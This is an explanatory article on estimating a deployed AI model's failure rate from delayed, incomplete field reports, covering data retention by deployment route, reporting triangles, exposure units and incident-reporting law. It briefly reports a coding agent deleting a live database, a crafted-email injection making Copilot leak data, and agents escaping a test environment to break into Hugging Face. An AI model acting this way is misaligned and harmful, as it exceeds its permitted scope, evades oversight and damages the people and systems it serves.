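# Estimating the failure rate of a deployed AI model from late and incomplete field reports

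## What the developer sees and what it has to infer

The failure rate of a deployed AI model is the number of failures it produces per unit of use, usually per million tasks. A failure is an event that meets a definition fixed in advance, whether or not anyone noticed it. Examples include a coding agent deleting a file outside its assignment and a support assistant quoting a refund policy that does not exist. The developer, the organisation that trains and supplies the model, often knows neither the number of failures nor the amount of use. Much of the use happens at deployers, organisations that run the model in their own product or work. The developer learns of failures there through field reports, which are records of suspected failures in real use. These reports arrive late, cover only a fraction of the failures, and come mostly from the deployers that look hardest for them.

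How much is missing depends first on the route by which the model reaches its users.

### Five routes to the user

The table gives the usual position under the terms in force in November 2026.

| Route | Can the developer count the use? | Can it look up the exchange that failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Yes | Usually, until the user deletes it |
| Its API | Yes, in requests | For about 30 days, if at all |
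| An API account without data retention | Yes, in requests | No |
| Another company's cloud platform | Only as far as the platform passes on totals | Usually not |
| Downloaded weights | No | No |

The developer holds nearly all the conversations from its own app. ChatGPT chats stay in the user's account until the user or a workspace policy removes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI may keep even temporary chats for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes a similar policy for the Claude consumer plans, under which Anthropic keeps de-identified copies for up to five years if the user allows training. A thumbs-down helps most, because Anthropic then stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. But nobody has marked which stored conversations contain errors, and access rules can keep engineers from reading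 those that no user flagged, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* mentions.

An API is the interface through which a deployer's software sends prompts to the model and receives responses. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same maximum, with exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for a group of highly capable models such as Claude Fable 5.2, for which it requires 30 days of retention. So a report that takes two months to arrive will usually concern an exchange the developer has already deleted, unless a safety classifier flagged it at the time. The log also ends with the response, so it doesn't show whether the deployer's software acted on a wrong answer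 or a person caught it first.

Some API customers have accounts without data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises these customers that it keeps no prompts or responses after processing and that its staff cannot review them. At the time, it was testing an automated system that looks for misuse across related interactions and gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic likewise keeps the results of its safety classifiers under such arrangements. These signals concern misuse, so they would not reveal an error such as a wrong total on an invoice. OpenAI can still see the volume of use, because it treats usage statistics and billing information as separate from customer content. Anthropic's *Covered Models* announces an intermediate option, due to roll out in phases from autumn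 2026, in which the monitoring data still exist but can be stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

Cloud platforms put another company between a model's developer and its users. AWS explains that developers whose models run on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers, cannot access the accounts in which their models run, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or completions. If a developer requires human review of the traffic as a condition of access, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5.2, AWS does the review itself and keeps the content for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Microsoft likewise says that OpenAI receives no prompts or completions when customers use its models on Microsoft's Foundry platform.

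However, who processes a customer's data depends on the product as well as the cloud. Anthropic is the data processor, the party that handles content on the customer's behalf, for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock, AWS has that role. Google Cloud offers Claude under both arrangements. The terms also change quickly. In June 2026, AWS still described a setting, compulsory for certain models, that let it share customers' data with the model's developer. By November, it called the setting legacy and shared no data. To know what its reports cover, a developer has to record the exact product each deployer uses, and the date.

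Anyone who downloads a model's weights, its numerical parameters, can run it on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that developers can then no longer observe how anyone uses, adapts or redistributes the model. They list some indirect signals, such as abuse patterns on comparable hosted systems and technical monitoring of publicly hosted derivatives, but acknowledge that these do not fully replace direct observation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the lack of central monitoring makes the risks harder to study.

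Releasing a model's weights also makes its failure rate harder to estimate. Once OpenAI had released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it could not add mitigations or revoke access, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a user's own data, can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the user intends no harm. After some months, people are using many versions with different failure rates, and a report may not identify which version failed.

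### From a failure to a report

Suppose a model inside a company's bookkeeping software reads an invoice for 1,540 euros in January and enters 1,450. A bookkeeper at one of the software company's customers may or may not notice the error when she reconciles the accounts at the end of the month. If she does, she has to attribute the error to the model, even though a smudged scan or a colleague's typing would explain it just as well. Then she has to report it to the software company, although she could correct the number in ten seconds and move on. The software company, which is the deployer here, has to rule out a fault in its own code and then pass the case to the developer. If it runs the model through a cloud platform, it may well complain only to the platform.

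The losses along this path multiply. Suppose a failure has to be noticed, blamed on the model, reported to the deployer and passed on to the developer, and 71% of the failures that reach each step get through it. Only about a quarter of all failures would then reach the developer, even though no single step would seem to lose an especially large share. The delays also add up. If the reconciliation comes three weeks after the failure, the bookkeeper writes a week later, and the report waits six weeks in the deployer's queue, it reaches the developer ten weeks after the failure.

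Delays can be much longer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in a public database that draws on media accounts. Reports sent directly to a developer should arrive sooner than those that depend on press coverage, so this figure indicates only the order of magnitude that delays can reach and shouldn't be used as an estimate for a particular developer.

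Five terms describe what this path does to the data. All of them have plain counterparts in product warranties.

- Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. A taxi that covers 60,000 miles in a year gives its gearbox twelve times the exposure of a private car that covers 5,000, although each counts as one car sold.
- Reporting delay is the time from a failure to the developer's receipt of its report. If a refrigerator stops cooling on 1 June and the shop forwards the owner's claim to the manufacturer on 1 August, the delay is two months.
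- Reporting share is the fraction of failures that anyone ever reports, however late. If 100 toasters break under warranty, 30 owners claim and 70 buy a new toaster, the reporting share is 30%.
- Right censoring means that observation of a unit stops before the unit fails, so that its failure time is known only to be later. A dishwasher sold two years ago and still running on the day of the analysis has a lifetime of more than two years, and the manufacturer can say nothing more exact.
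- Truncation means that a unit or event enters the data only if its time falls in a certain range. A manufacturer that first learns of a washing machine from a claim under a two-year warranty has no record of the machines that lasted longer. The average age at failure in its files will be under two years however durable the machines are.

Censoring and truncation differ in whether the analyst knows that the unit exists. A deployer that has used the developer's API for five months without a failure is a censored observation, because the developer knows its name and volume of use and can include both in the analysis. A company that downloaded the weights is truncated if the developer would learn of it only through a failure report. Truncation also affects reports. A failure that happens in April but is reported in June does not appear in a file that closes on 30 April.

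### The basic equation

For the failures of any one month, these quantities combine as follows:

expected reports to date = exposure × failure rate × reporting share × fraction already arrived

Exposure times failure rate gives the expected number of failures. Multiplying by the reporting share gives the expected number that someone will eventually report, and multiplying by the last factor gives the expected number reported so far. The equation assumes that every report describes a real failure and that nobody counts the same failure twice.

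*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation for public incident databases, where the raw count depends on how likely people are to report incidents, how much the systems are used, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. Abraham and colleagues add the reporting lag. A change in any of these four factors can make the count rise or fall.

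An invented example makes the equation concrete, and because its true rate is known, it can test each correction. A developer's model carries out 10 million tasks in January, 20 million in February, 40 million in March and 80 million in April. It fails 8 times per million tasks in every month. Deployers eventually report 25% of the failures. Of these reports, 40% arrive in the month of the failure, 30% one month later, 20% after two months and 10% after three. At the end of April the position is this:

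| Month of failure | Tasks (millions) | Failures | Ever reported | Fraction arrived | Reports held | Reports held per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 2.0 |
| February | 20 | 160 | 40 | 90% | 36 | 1.8 |
| March | 40 | 320 | 80 | 70% | 56 | 1.4 |
| April | 80 | 640 | 160 | 40% | 64 | 0.8 |

The developer knows how many tasks the model has handled and how many reports have arrived, but it has to infer how many failures occurred, how many of them deployers will ever report and what fraction of those reports it already has. The model has not changed since January, but dividing reports by tasks, as in the last column, makes it seem to have improved by 60% by April. This is because most of April's reports have not arrived yet.

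Sorting the same 176 reports by delay gives a reporting triangle, a table of reports by month of failure and months of delay, in which the recent corner is still empty:

| Month of failure | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| February | 16 | 12 | 8 | |
| March | 32 | 24 | | |
| April | 64 | | | |

A developer that files reports by date of receipt reads this table along its diagonals. It received 8 reports in January, 22 in February, 48 in March and 98 in April. Set against the tasks of the same months, that is 0.8, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 per million, so the model now appears to have got worse. One inbox thus supports two opposite stories about a constant rate, depending on which date the clerk typed in. (The counts here equal their expected values exactly. Real ones would scatter, January's 20 by four or five in either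 direction.)

The empty corner of the triangle is the easier problem to correct. The older rows show how reports arrive over time, and the chain-ladder method from insurance uses that pattern to complete the newer rows. A perfect completion would bring the four months to 20, 40, 80 and 160 reports, or 2.0 per million tasks in each month. This would remove the false improvement, but the estimate would still be only a quarter of the true rate.

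Further work on the reports cannot close that gap. The figure of 2.0 is the failure rate multiplied by the reporting share. It could come from a rate of 2 with every failure reported, 4 with half reported, 8 with a quarter, or 200 with one in a hundred. Each pair gives the same expected number of reports in every cell of the triangle. The scatter around those numbers does not distinguish the pairs either. If failures occur independently, their count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, with mean exposure × rate. If each failure then has the same independent chance of being reported, the reports also follow a Poisson distribution, with mean exposure × rate × share. Ten years of reports could therefore be statistically identical at rates of 4 and 200. Only outside information, such as an audit of randomly chosen tasks, can tell the two apart.

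Reports alone give a lower bound on the failure rate. The reporting share cannot exceed 100%, so a corrected figure of 2.0 means a true rate of at least about 2 per million, apart from chance and mistaken reports. Reports can also show a trend if the share stays the same from month to month, because the corrected figure then rises and falls in step with the failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute values for this reason. But a constant share is a strong assumption. If the corrected figure dropped from 2.0 to 1.0 in May, the model might be failing half as often, or a large deployer might have closed the support desk that used to file its reports. Where the developer cannot count tasks, as with downloaded weights, it cannot calculate the corrected figure at all, because the same 20 reports could come from 10 million tasks or from 500 million.

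Manufacturers, insurers and epidemiologists have methods for late and incomplete reports because they have to act before the count is complete. A manufacturer sets money aside for claims on goods it has already sold. In *Statistical Analysis of Product Warranty Data*, Lawless (1998) reviews ways to predict those claims and estimate field reliability from the same records. An insurer closing its books for the year owes money for accidents that nobody has reported to it yet. Health departments choose measures against an outbreak before all the test results are in, and Abraham and colleagues describe correcting for delays and dividing by exposure to inform those choices.

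AI developers can borrow from all of these fields, but how useful each one is depends on how the model is deployed. A car maker knows how many cars it sold, and the owner of a broken car has a reason to report it because of the repair bill. A developer with a metered API knows how much its model is used, but its users seldom have a similar reason to report failures. For models that run on other people's machines, epidemiology is a closer match. Mengesha and colleagues compare these AI systems to pathogens, which also reach populations of unknown size and are reported patchily.

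## Defining a failure and measuring how much the model is used

The example in the last section assumed that every report described a real failure, that no failure was reported twice, and that somebody had counted the tasks. In practice, the developer can't rely on any of these. Before dividing failures by use, the developer has to define what counts as a failure and choose a unit for measuring use.

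### A definition that two reviewers apply alike

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system should work, and documented evidence. For field reports, the definition must also lead two people who read the same report separately to the same verdict. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the countable event and the period. For the bookkeeping software, this means counting how many of the invoices the model reads in the live product each month get a wrong total. Reviewers still need rules for borderline cases.

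| Part of the definition | Rule | A case it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The model returns a total that differs from the printed one by at least a cent | The bookkeeper corrects the total before saving it: still a failure |
| Severity class | A: someone corrects the total before saving. B: the wrong total enters the accounts. C: someone pays the wrong amount | The accounts are wrong but nobody has paid yet: B, changed to C if payment follows |
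| Operating conditions | Printed invoices that a person can read, in a supported language, processed by a named model version | A coffee stain covers the total: leave the invoice out of both the failures and the tasks |
| Fault | The model's, if the log shows the right image going in and a wrong total coming out | The software sent a page from another invoice: a product fault |

Under the event rule, it is not a failure if the model returns no total and asks a person to look. Pan and colleagues likewise treat abstaining or escalating as reliable behaviour when the system lacks the information to answer. They would also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. Evaluators in a laboratory can identify these cases by reading the reasoning, but bookkeepers will not report a correct total, so these cases need their own definition and rate.

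Severity depends partly on the deployer. The same misread invoice belongs in class A at a firm that checks every entry and in class C at one that pays automatically, so the severity class should not determine whether an event counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, but they note that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Those few can dominate the average, so a separate rate for each class is more informative.

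The definition of a failure also has to separate demonstrations from events in real use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In one, a live database was deleted, reportedly by a coding agent on the programming platform Replit. In another, researchers used a crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, with no documented harm to any customer. Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations make up 285 of the records, and only five of those involved actual harm. A demonstration proves that a failure is possible, but it should be left out of the field rate because it isn't part of any task in the developer's exposure count.

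Fault is the hardest part to settle. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed on its own. Pan and colleagues sort causes into four levels, all of which can be involved in one incident: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and checks its steps, the agent's conduct, and the network or governance around it. A developer that wants a failure rate for its model therefore needs a category for undetermined fault, and should calculate the rate with and without those cases. The difference can be large. Among the events that Kumar and colleagues attributed to an agent's own action, 33% involved actual harm, but different decisions on 113 debatable records could put that share anywhere between 27% and 42%.

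The way to test a definition is to give two reviewers the same random batch of reports and keep each from seeing the other's labels. Raw agreement flatters them. If each accepts 80% of reports, they will agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes this part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on 86% of reports then gives a kappa of 0.56, so the reviewers achieved little more than half of the possible improvement over chance. The reports they disagreed on show which rule needs rewriting. The labels have to be independent, though. In the registry, the second reviewer could see the first's labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic.

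### Duplicates and false reports

Suppose the developer in the running example had received 250 reports by the end of April, of which 30 repeated others and 44 described no failure. Removing these 74 leaves the 176 reports in the reporting triangle.

Whether two reports are duplicates depends on the unit the developer is counting. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidate records, and they give each attack campaign a single record, however many traces it left. This suits a catalogue of the ways agents fail, but it would distort a failure rate per task. If a faulty update makes the model misread 300 invoices, the model has failed 300 times, and merging those failures would lower the failure count without changing the task count. Reports of the same misread invoice from a customer, the deployer and a journalist should be merged, because they describe one failure. A request identifier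 usually shows whether reports describe the same failure. Without one, reviewers have to compare the deployer, the time and the content, and log each merge so that they can undo it.

Counting records in a news-based database can greatly overstate or understate the number of harms. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries on chatbots and self-harm in an OECD incident monitor. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained. In another database, 12 matching records gave an assessed count of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from two such general articles.

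Warranty analysts have long dealt with false reports too. Summit (2012), in *Modelling component reliability using warranty data*, lists the standard assumptions, including that every failure during the warranty leads to a claim and that every claim is valid. Wu (2011), in *Warranty Claim Analysis Considering Human Factors*, drops both assumptions. Owners file claims for laptops they have spilled water on and devices they have not learned to operate, and claims due to such human factors may exceed 10% of the total. In electronics, workshops find no fault in up to half of reported failures.

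But a device reported as "no fault found" may still have failed. Wu names intermittent failures, in which a device stops, recovers after a restart and then works on the workbench, as one of the main causes of these reports. *Product Life Predictions from Warranty Data* (1996) accordingly treats records in which the workshop found no trouble as something to correct for, along with duplicates and misdiagnoses.

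Language models routinely fail intermittently because their output is usually partly random. If a model misreads a certain invoice one time in twenty, a single replay will be correct 95% of the time, and twenty replays will all be correct 36% of the time. The log of the original exchange is much better evidence, but the developer may have deleted it by the time the report arrives. Reviewers therefore need three verdicts: confirmed, refuted and unresolved.

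With a known fraction *f* of false reports, the correction is simple:

genuine reports = distinct reports × (1 − *f*)

In the example, *f* is 20% in every month, so the 25, 45, 70 and 80 distinct reports about January to April become 20, 36, 56 and 64.

In practice the developer has to estimate *f* from a random sample of reports. Say reviewers examine 55 of the 220, confirm 33, refute 11 and cannot resolve the other 11. If all the unresolved reports were false, there would be 132 genuine reports among the 220. If all were real, there would be 176. The true number in this example is 176, so counting every "no fault found" case as false would have cut the estimated rate by a quarter. Sampling error adds uncertainty even if the reviewers resolve every case. If they find 11 false reports, a margin of two standard errors gives anything from 155 to 197 genuine ones.

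The fraction of reports that are false, *f*, also changes when the model changes. Mistaken complaints probably depend more on the number of users than on the number of failures. Once all reports are in, the example has 2.0 genuine and 0.5 false reports per million tasks. If a new version fails half as often and users complain mistakenly as often as before, the developer gets 1.0 genuine and 0.5 false reports, and *f* rises from 20% to a third. A developer who still used 20% would estimate 1.2 genuine reports and conclude that failures had fallen by 40%, when they had fallen by 50%. Wu expects *f* to fall over time as owners learn to use a product. The safest course is to estimate *f* from a new sample after every release.

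### Choosing a unit of exposure

Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of use as well as an accurate count of failures. Pan and colleagues examined 479 disengagements, occasions on which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, at four companies in California. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. Kumar and colleagues calculate no failure rates from their registry, because nobody knows how many agents were running while the 487 events occurred. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss US crash reports that lack mileage. They consider exposure part of what an evaluator sets out to measure, and say evaluators should choose it before the analysis.

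With a good unit of usage, doubling the amount of the same work doubles both the number of units and the expected number of failures. Several units pass this test as long as the kind of work stays the same, but when it changes, their counts no longer change in proportion to one another.

| Unit | Where it fits | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Token, a fragment of text and the usual basis for billing | Errors that become likelier with each passage of text, such as invented citations | A model that writes longer answers seems more reliable |
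| Request | Single-step work, such as sorting emails | An agent that splits a job into more calls seems more reliable |
| Task | Work that a user would call done or botched | Deployers draw the boundaries of a task differently |
| Agent hour | Agents that run for long periods without distinct tasks | A faster model does more in an hour and seems less reliable |
| Deployer-month | Cases where the developer knows only who its customers are | A bank and a two-person start-up count the same |

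The choice can reverse a comparison between deployers. For example, among the deployers that account for January's 10 million tasks, one runs a support assistant that needs two requests per task, and another runs a coding agent that needs 40. We count all their failures, reported or not, so that reporting habits don't affect the comparison.

| | Support assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (millions) | 4 | 0.5 |
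| Requests (millions) | 8 | 20 |
| Failures | 20 | 15 |
| Failures per million requests | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Failures per million tasks | 5 | 30 |

The support assistant fails more than three times as often as the coding agent per request, but the coding agent fails six times as often per task. When failures are this rare, the chance that a task fails is close to the chance that a request fails times the number of requests in the task. The coding agent makes twenty times as many requests per task, which outweighs its lower failure rate per request.

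For most purposes the rate per task is better than the rate per request, because a customer who hands over a job wants to know whether it will go wrong. An engineer looking for the weak step in an agent may prefer the rate per request. But that rate can mislead even when all the data come from one deployer. If an update lets the coding agent do the same work with 20 requests instead of 40, and it still fails at 15 jobs, its failures per million requests double while its users notice no difference.

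### When use is recorded only after a failure

Carmakers face a similar choice, because cars wear out with both time and mileage. A typical North American warranty ends after 3 years or 36,000 miles, whichever comes first. The maker can work out a car's age from its date of sale, but usually learns the mileage only when the car comes in for repair. *Analysis of Reliability and Warranty Claims in Products with Age and Usage Scales* (Lawless, Crowder and Lee) covers one type of claim on 44,890 cars from a single plant. Only 1,270 of the cars had such a claim, so the mileage of the other 97% was unknown.

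Repaired cars are a biased sample of all cars because cars that are driven more are more likely to fail. Suppose half of the cars cover 5,000 miles a year and half cover 15,000, and failures are rare and proportional to distance. Three quarters of the repaired cars will then be high-mileage ones, and the repaired cars will average 12,500 miles, compared with 10,000 for all cars. A maker that used the repaired cars' average for all cars would overstate the total distance driven by 25% and understate the failure rate per mile by 20%. Lawless and colleagues found the same bias in simulated data.

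If failures are proportional to distance, weighting each repaired car by one divided by its annual mileage corrects the average exactly. In this example the weighted average is 10,000 again. But the analyst rarely knows that the proportionality holds. In the model that Lawless and colleagues use, the expected number of claims on a car of age *t* with annual mileage *z* depends on *t* × *z*^β. Only age matters if β is 0, and only total distance matters if β is 1. They obtained a β of 0.58 when they estimated the mileage distribution together with the rest of the model. Assuming a median of 12,182 miles a year instead gave 0.62, and assuming 14,880 gave 0.31, but the predicted number of claims hardly changed. A poor estimate of mileage is therefore good enough for a maker that only wants to budget for repairs, but not for one that wants to know whether distance or age causes the failures.

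Better data on use have to come from outside the claims. Lawless and colleagues suggest a survey of cars that have had no claim, or mileage readings from cars that came in for any kind of repair. Any outside estimate has to describe the same population of cars. Summit modelled claims by age, which the Australian carmaker he studied knew accurately, instead of by mileage, because some of its dealers had entered false distances just to complete a compulsory field.

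For AI developers, the bias matters most when they can't measure how much a model is used. Companies that report failures of a downloaded model are likely to be heavy users, so their average use is a poor guide to how much other companies use it. The developer may also not know when use began. *On Analysis of Incomplete Field Failure Data* (2014) deals with a similar problem for manufacturers that sell through shops and generally don't know the sale date of a unit that is never returned. Likewise, a developer can't tell whether a company that downloaded the model but never reported a failure started using it the next day, a year later or never.

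### Billing records and proxies

Developers that measure use usually do so through their billing systems. API billing records list tokens and requests by account, date and model version, but they don't show which requests belong to the same task, which were retries, or which came from a test suite instead of a customer. They include use through other companies' cloud platforms only as totals, if at all, and they don't include use of downloaded weights.

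To convert requests into tasks, the developer needs the number of requests per task for each deployer, or at least for each kind of product. It can ask deployers for this number or estimate it from a sample of traffic where it has access. Using a single average for all deployers would distort their failure rates. The two deployers above made 28 million requests for 4.5 million tasks, or 6.2 per task. Dividing each deployer's requests by 6.2 would give the support assistant 1.3 million tasks instead of 4 million and the coding agent 3.2 million instead of 0.5 million. The support assistant would then seem to fail about 16 times per million tasks and the coding agent about 5 times, which reverses the true order.

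When analysts can't measure use directly, they turn to proxies, quantities that they hope rise and fall with use. A proxy can give the correct trend even if it gives the wrong level. If downloads are always a tenth of monthly users, failures per download will rise and fall with failures per user. If that ratio changes, the trend will be wrong too. For example, if downloads per user double over a year, an unchanged failure rate will seem to halve.

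Deepfake tools have no equivalent of mileage to measure their use, so Abraham and colleagues used a proxy. They counted the stars, or public bookmarks, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake projects, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools falling out of use. From February to September 2025, their data contained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Relative to the stars and to media attention, however, the incidents were back near their historical average. The researchers leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or whether stars and media attention had simply grown faster than incidents.

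GitHub stars may not track use, because a star takes one click and the person who gives it may never run the program. A star also counts the same whether that person makes a thousand fake videos or none, and customers of commercial deepfake websites may never visit GitHub. Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6 and 12 months for a star's weight and still found a lasting increase in risk from March 2022. The result therefore doesn't depend on how fast stars lose their weight, but this doesn't show that stars track use. Their self-driving data measure use more directly, because California publishes the miles driven. In those data, incident counts stayed flat while incidents per mile declined, although the decline was small enough to be chance.

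Mengesha and colleagues built a more direct proxy from several published figures. They estimated that US users had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses grew by a factor of 1.7 while conversations grew by a factor of 3, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. But they calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a share of bad responses inferred from OpenAI's figures for its own models. Dividing by the number of conversations mostly gives back that share. The fall in the rate therefore largely reflects the improvement OpenAI reported, extended to all chatbots, and the user numbers affect it only by determining how much weight each month gets.

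A developer can check a proxy wherever it knows the true use. For example, it could ask a few companies that host its open-weight model for their monthly task totals and see whether downloads kept pace with them. If no such check is possible, the range of plausible values may be too wide to estimate any rate. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and giving none will often be right for downloaded weights. The developer can still publish a rate for its metered use and list the other reports separately as evidence of how the model fails. Pan and colleagues use incident accounts without a denominator only as this kind of evidence.

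## Getting deployers to send usable reports

Deployers have to supply the request identifiers, task counts and other details that make a complaint usable as data, but most have little reason to collect them. Some legislatures now require reports of AI failures, but mainly to warn authorities about rare and severe events. So a developer that wants to estimate a failure rate has to ask for better records in its contracts with deployers.

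### What the law requires in December 2026

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline, from awareness | Threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
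| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation using a high-risk system, to the system's provider and then the authorities | Immediately | Serious incident | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Serious incident | August 2026, on paper |
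| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of one of the largest general-purpose models, to the AI Office | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Serious incident | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Critical safety incident | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Critical safety incident | January 2027 |
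| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Critical safety incident | January 2027 |

The AI Act uses the word "deployer" more narrowly than engineers do. If a software firm uses another company's model to build a tool for screening job applications and sells it to employers, the model's developer would call the firm a deployer. Under the act, the firm is the *provider* of the tool and the employers are its *deployers*. The act classes hiring tools as high-risk, along with safety components of regulated products and systems used in education and law enforcement.

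A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The act doesn't require anyone to report ordinary incidents, as the European Commission (2025) confirms in its draft guidance. An employer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the tool's provider first. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the draft would require the employer to report the incident instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

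Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it will probably produce few reports before 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the act in July, postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III among the rules for high-risk systems, according to its text on EUR-Lex. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and these start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for safety components. The Omnibus also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly.

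The guidance on Article 73 isn't final either. The Commission was supposed to issue it by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft that September. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still described the final version as unpublished in late July 2026, and the Commission doesn't seem to have published it since.

Article 72 is more useful for estimating a failure rate because it covers more than serious incidents. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including data from the organisations that use it. But it doesn't prescribe a common format. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a template for the monitoring plan, and the Commission is instead to publish a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

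Article 55 covers the models themselves, but only those that the act considers to pose a systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement that their developers track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise a first report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved: 2 days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

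The three state laws put the reporting duty on developers of frontier models (the most capable ones), not on the companies that use them. The time limit is 15 days in California (Mayer Brown, 2025) and 72 hours in Illinois and New York (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only California's law is in force. The others take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026; Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

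Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three define a critical safety incident in the same words. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the definition covers even the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under EU law but warn that future incidents may not be. In November, the Governor of California's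 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, but these are not yet law.

### Why legal reports cannot supply a failure rate

None of these deadlines limits the reporting delay, which starts when the failure happens. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the 15 days run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a hiring tool unlawfully rejects older applicants throughout the year, and the employer audits its decisions every January. When the audit finds the rejections, they will be six months old on average, and the oldest will be twelve months old. A provider that reports them all 15 days later has met the deadline. In a reporting triangle, these reports would lie along a single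 diagonal, because they arrive in one month but concern failures from twelve different months.

Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, with a full one to follow. This is sensible for a warning system, but investigators will have examined recent reports less thoroughly than old ones. Some of the recent ones will turn out to be unrelated to the AI system. The newest months may therefore have a higher fraction of false reports, and a developer that corrects every month by the same fraction would then overestimate recent failures.

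The severity thresholds exclude nearly all failures from legal reporting. In the running example, the model fails 1,200 times from January to April. If one failure in a thousand causes harm serious enough to report, we would expect 1.2 legal reports even with perfect compliance, and under a Poisson distribution the chance of receiving none is 30%. If the model failed twice as often, we would expect 2.4 reports, and the chance of receiving none would still be 9%. Receiving exactly one report would be unsurprising at either failure rate.

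The developer also can't multiply the serious cases by a thousand to recover the total, because the ratio depends on what deployers do with the model's output. If a large deployer starts having an employee approve every payment, serious cases will fall even though the model misreads as many invoices as before.

Many legal reports also bypass the model's developer. In the hiring example, the employer tells the software firm, and the software firm tells a national authority. Article 73 requires the authority to notify the Commission and, in cases involving fundamental rights, the public bodies that protect those rights. It doesn't require anyone to notify the company whose model the tool uses, so that company learns of the case through Article 73 only if it also provides the tool.

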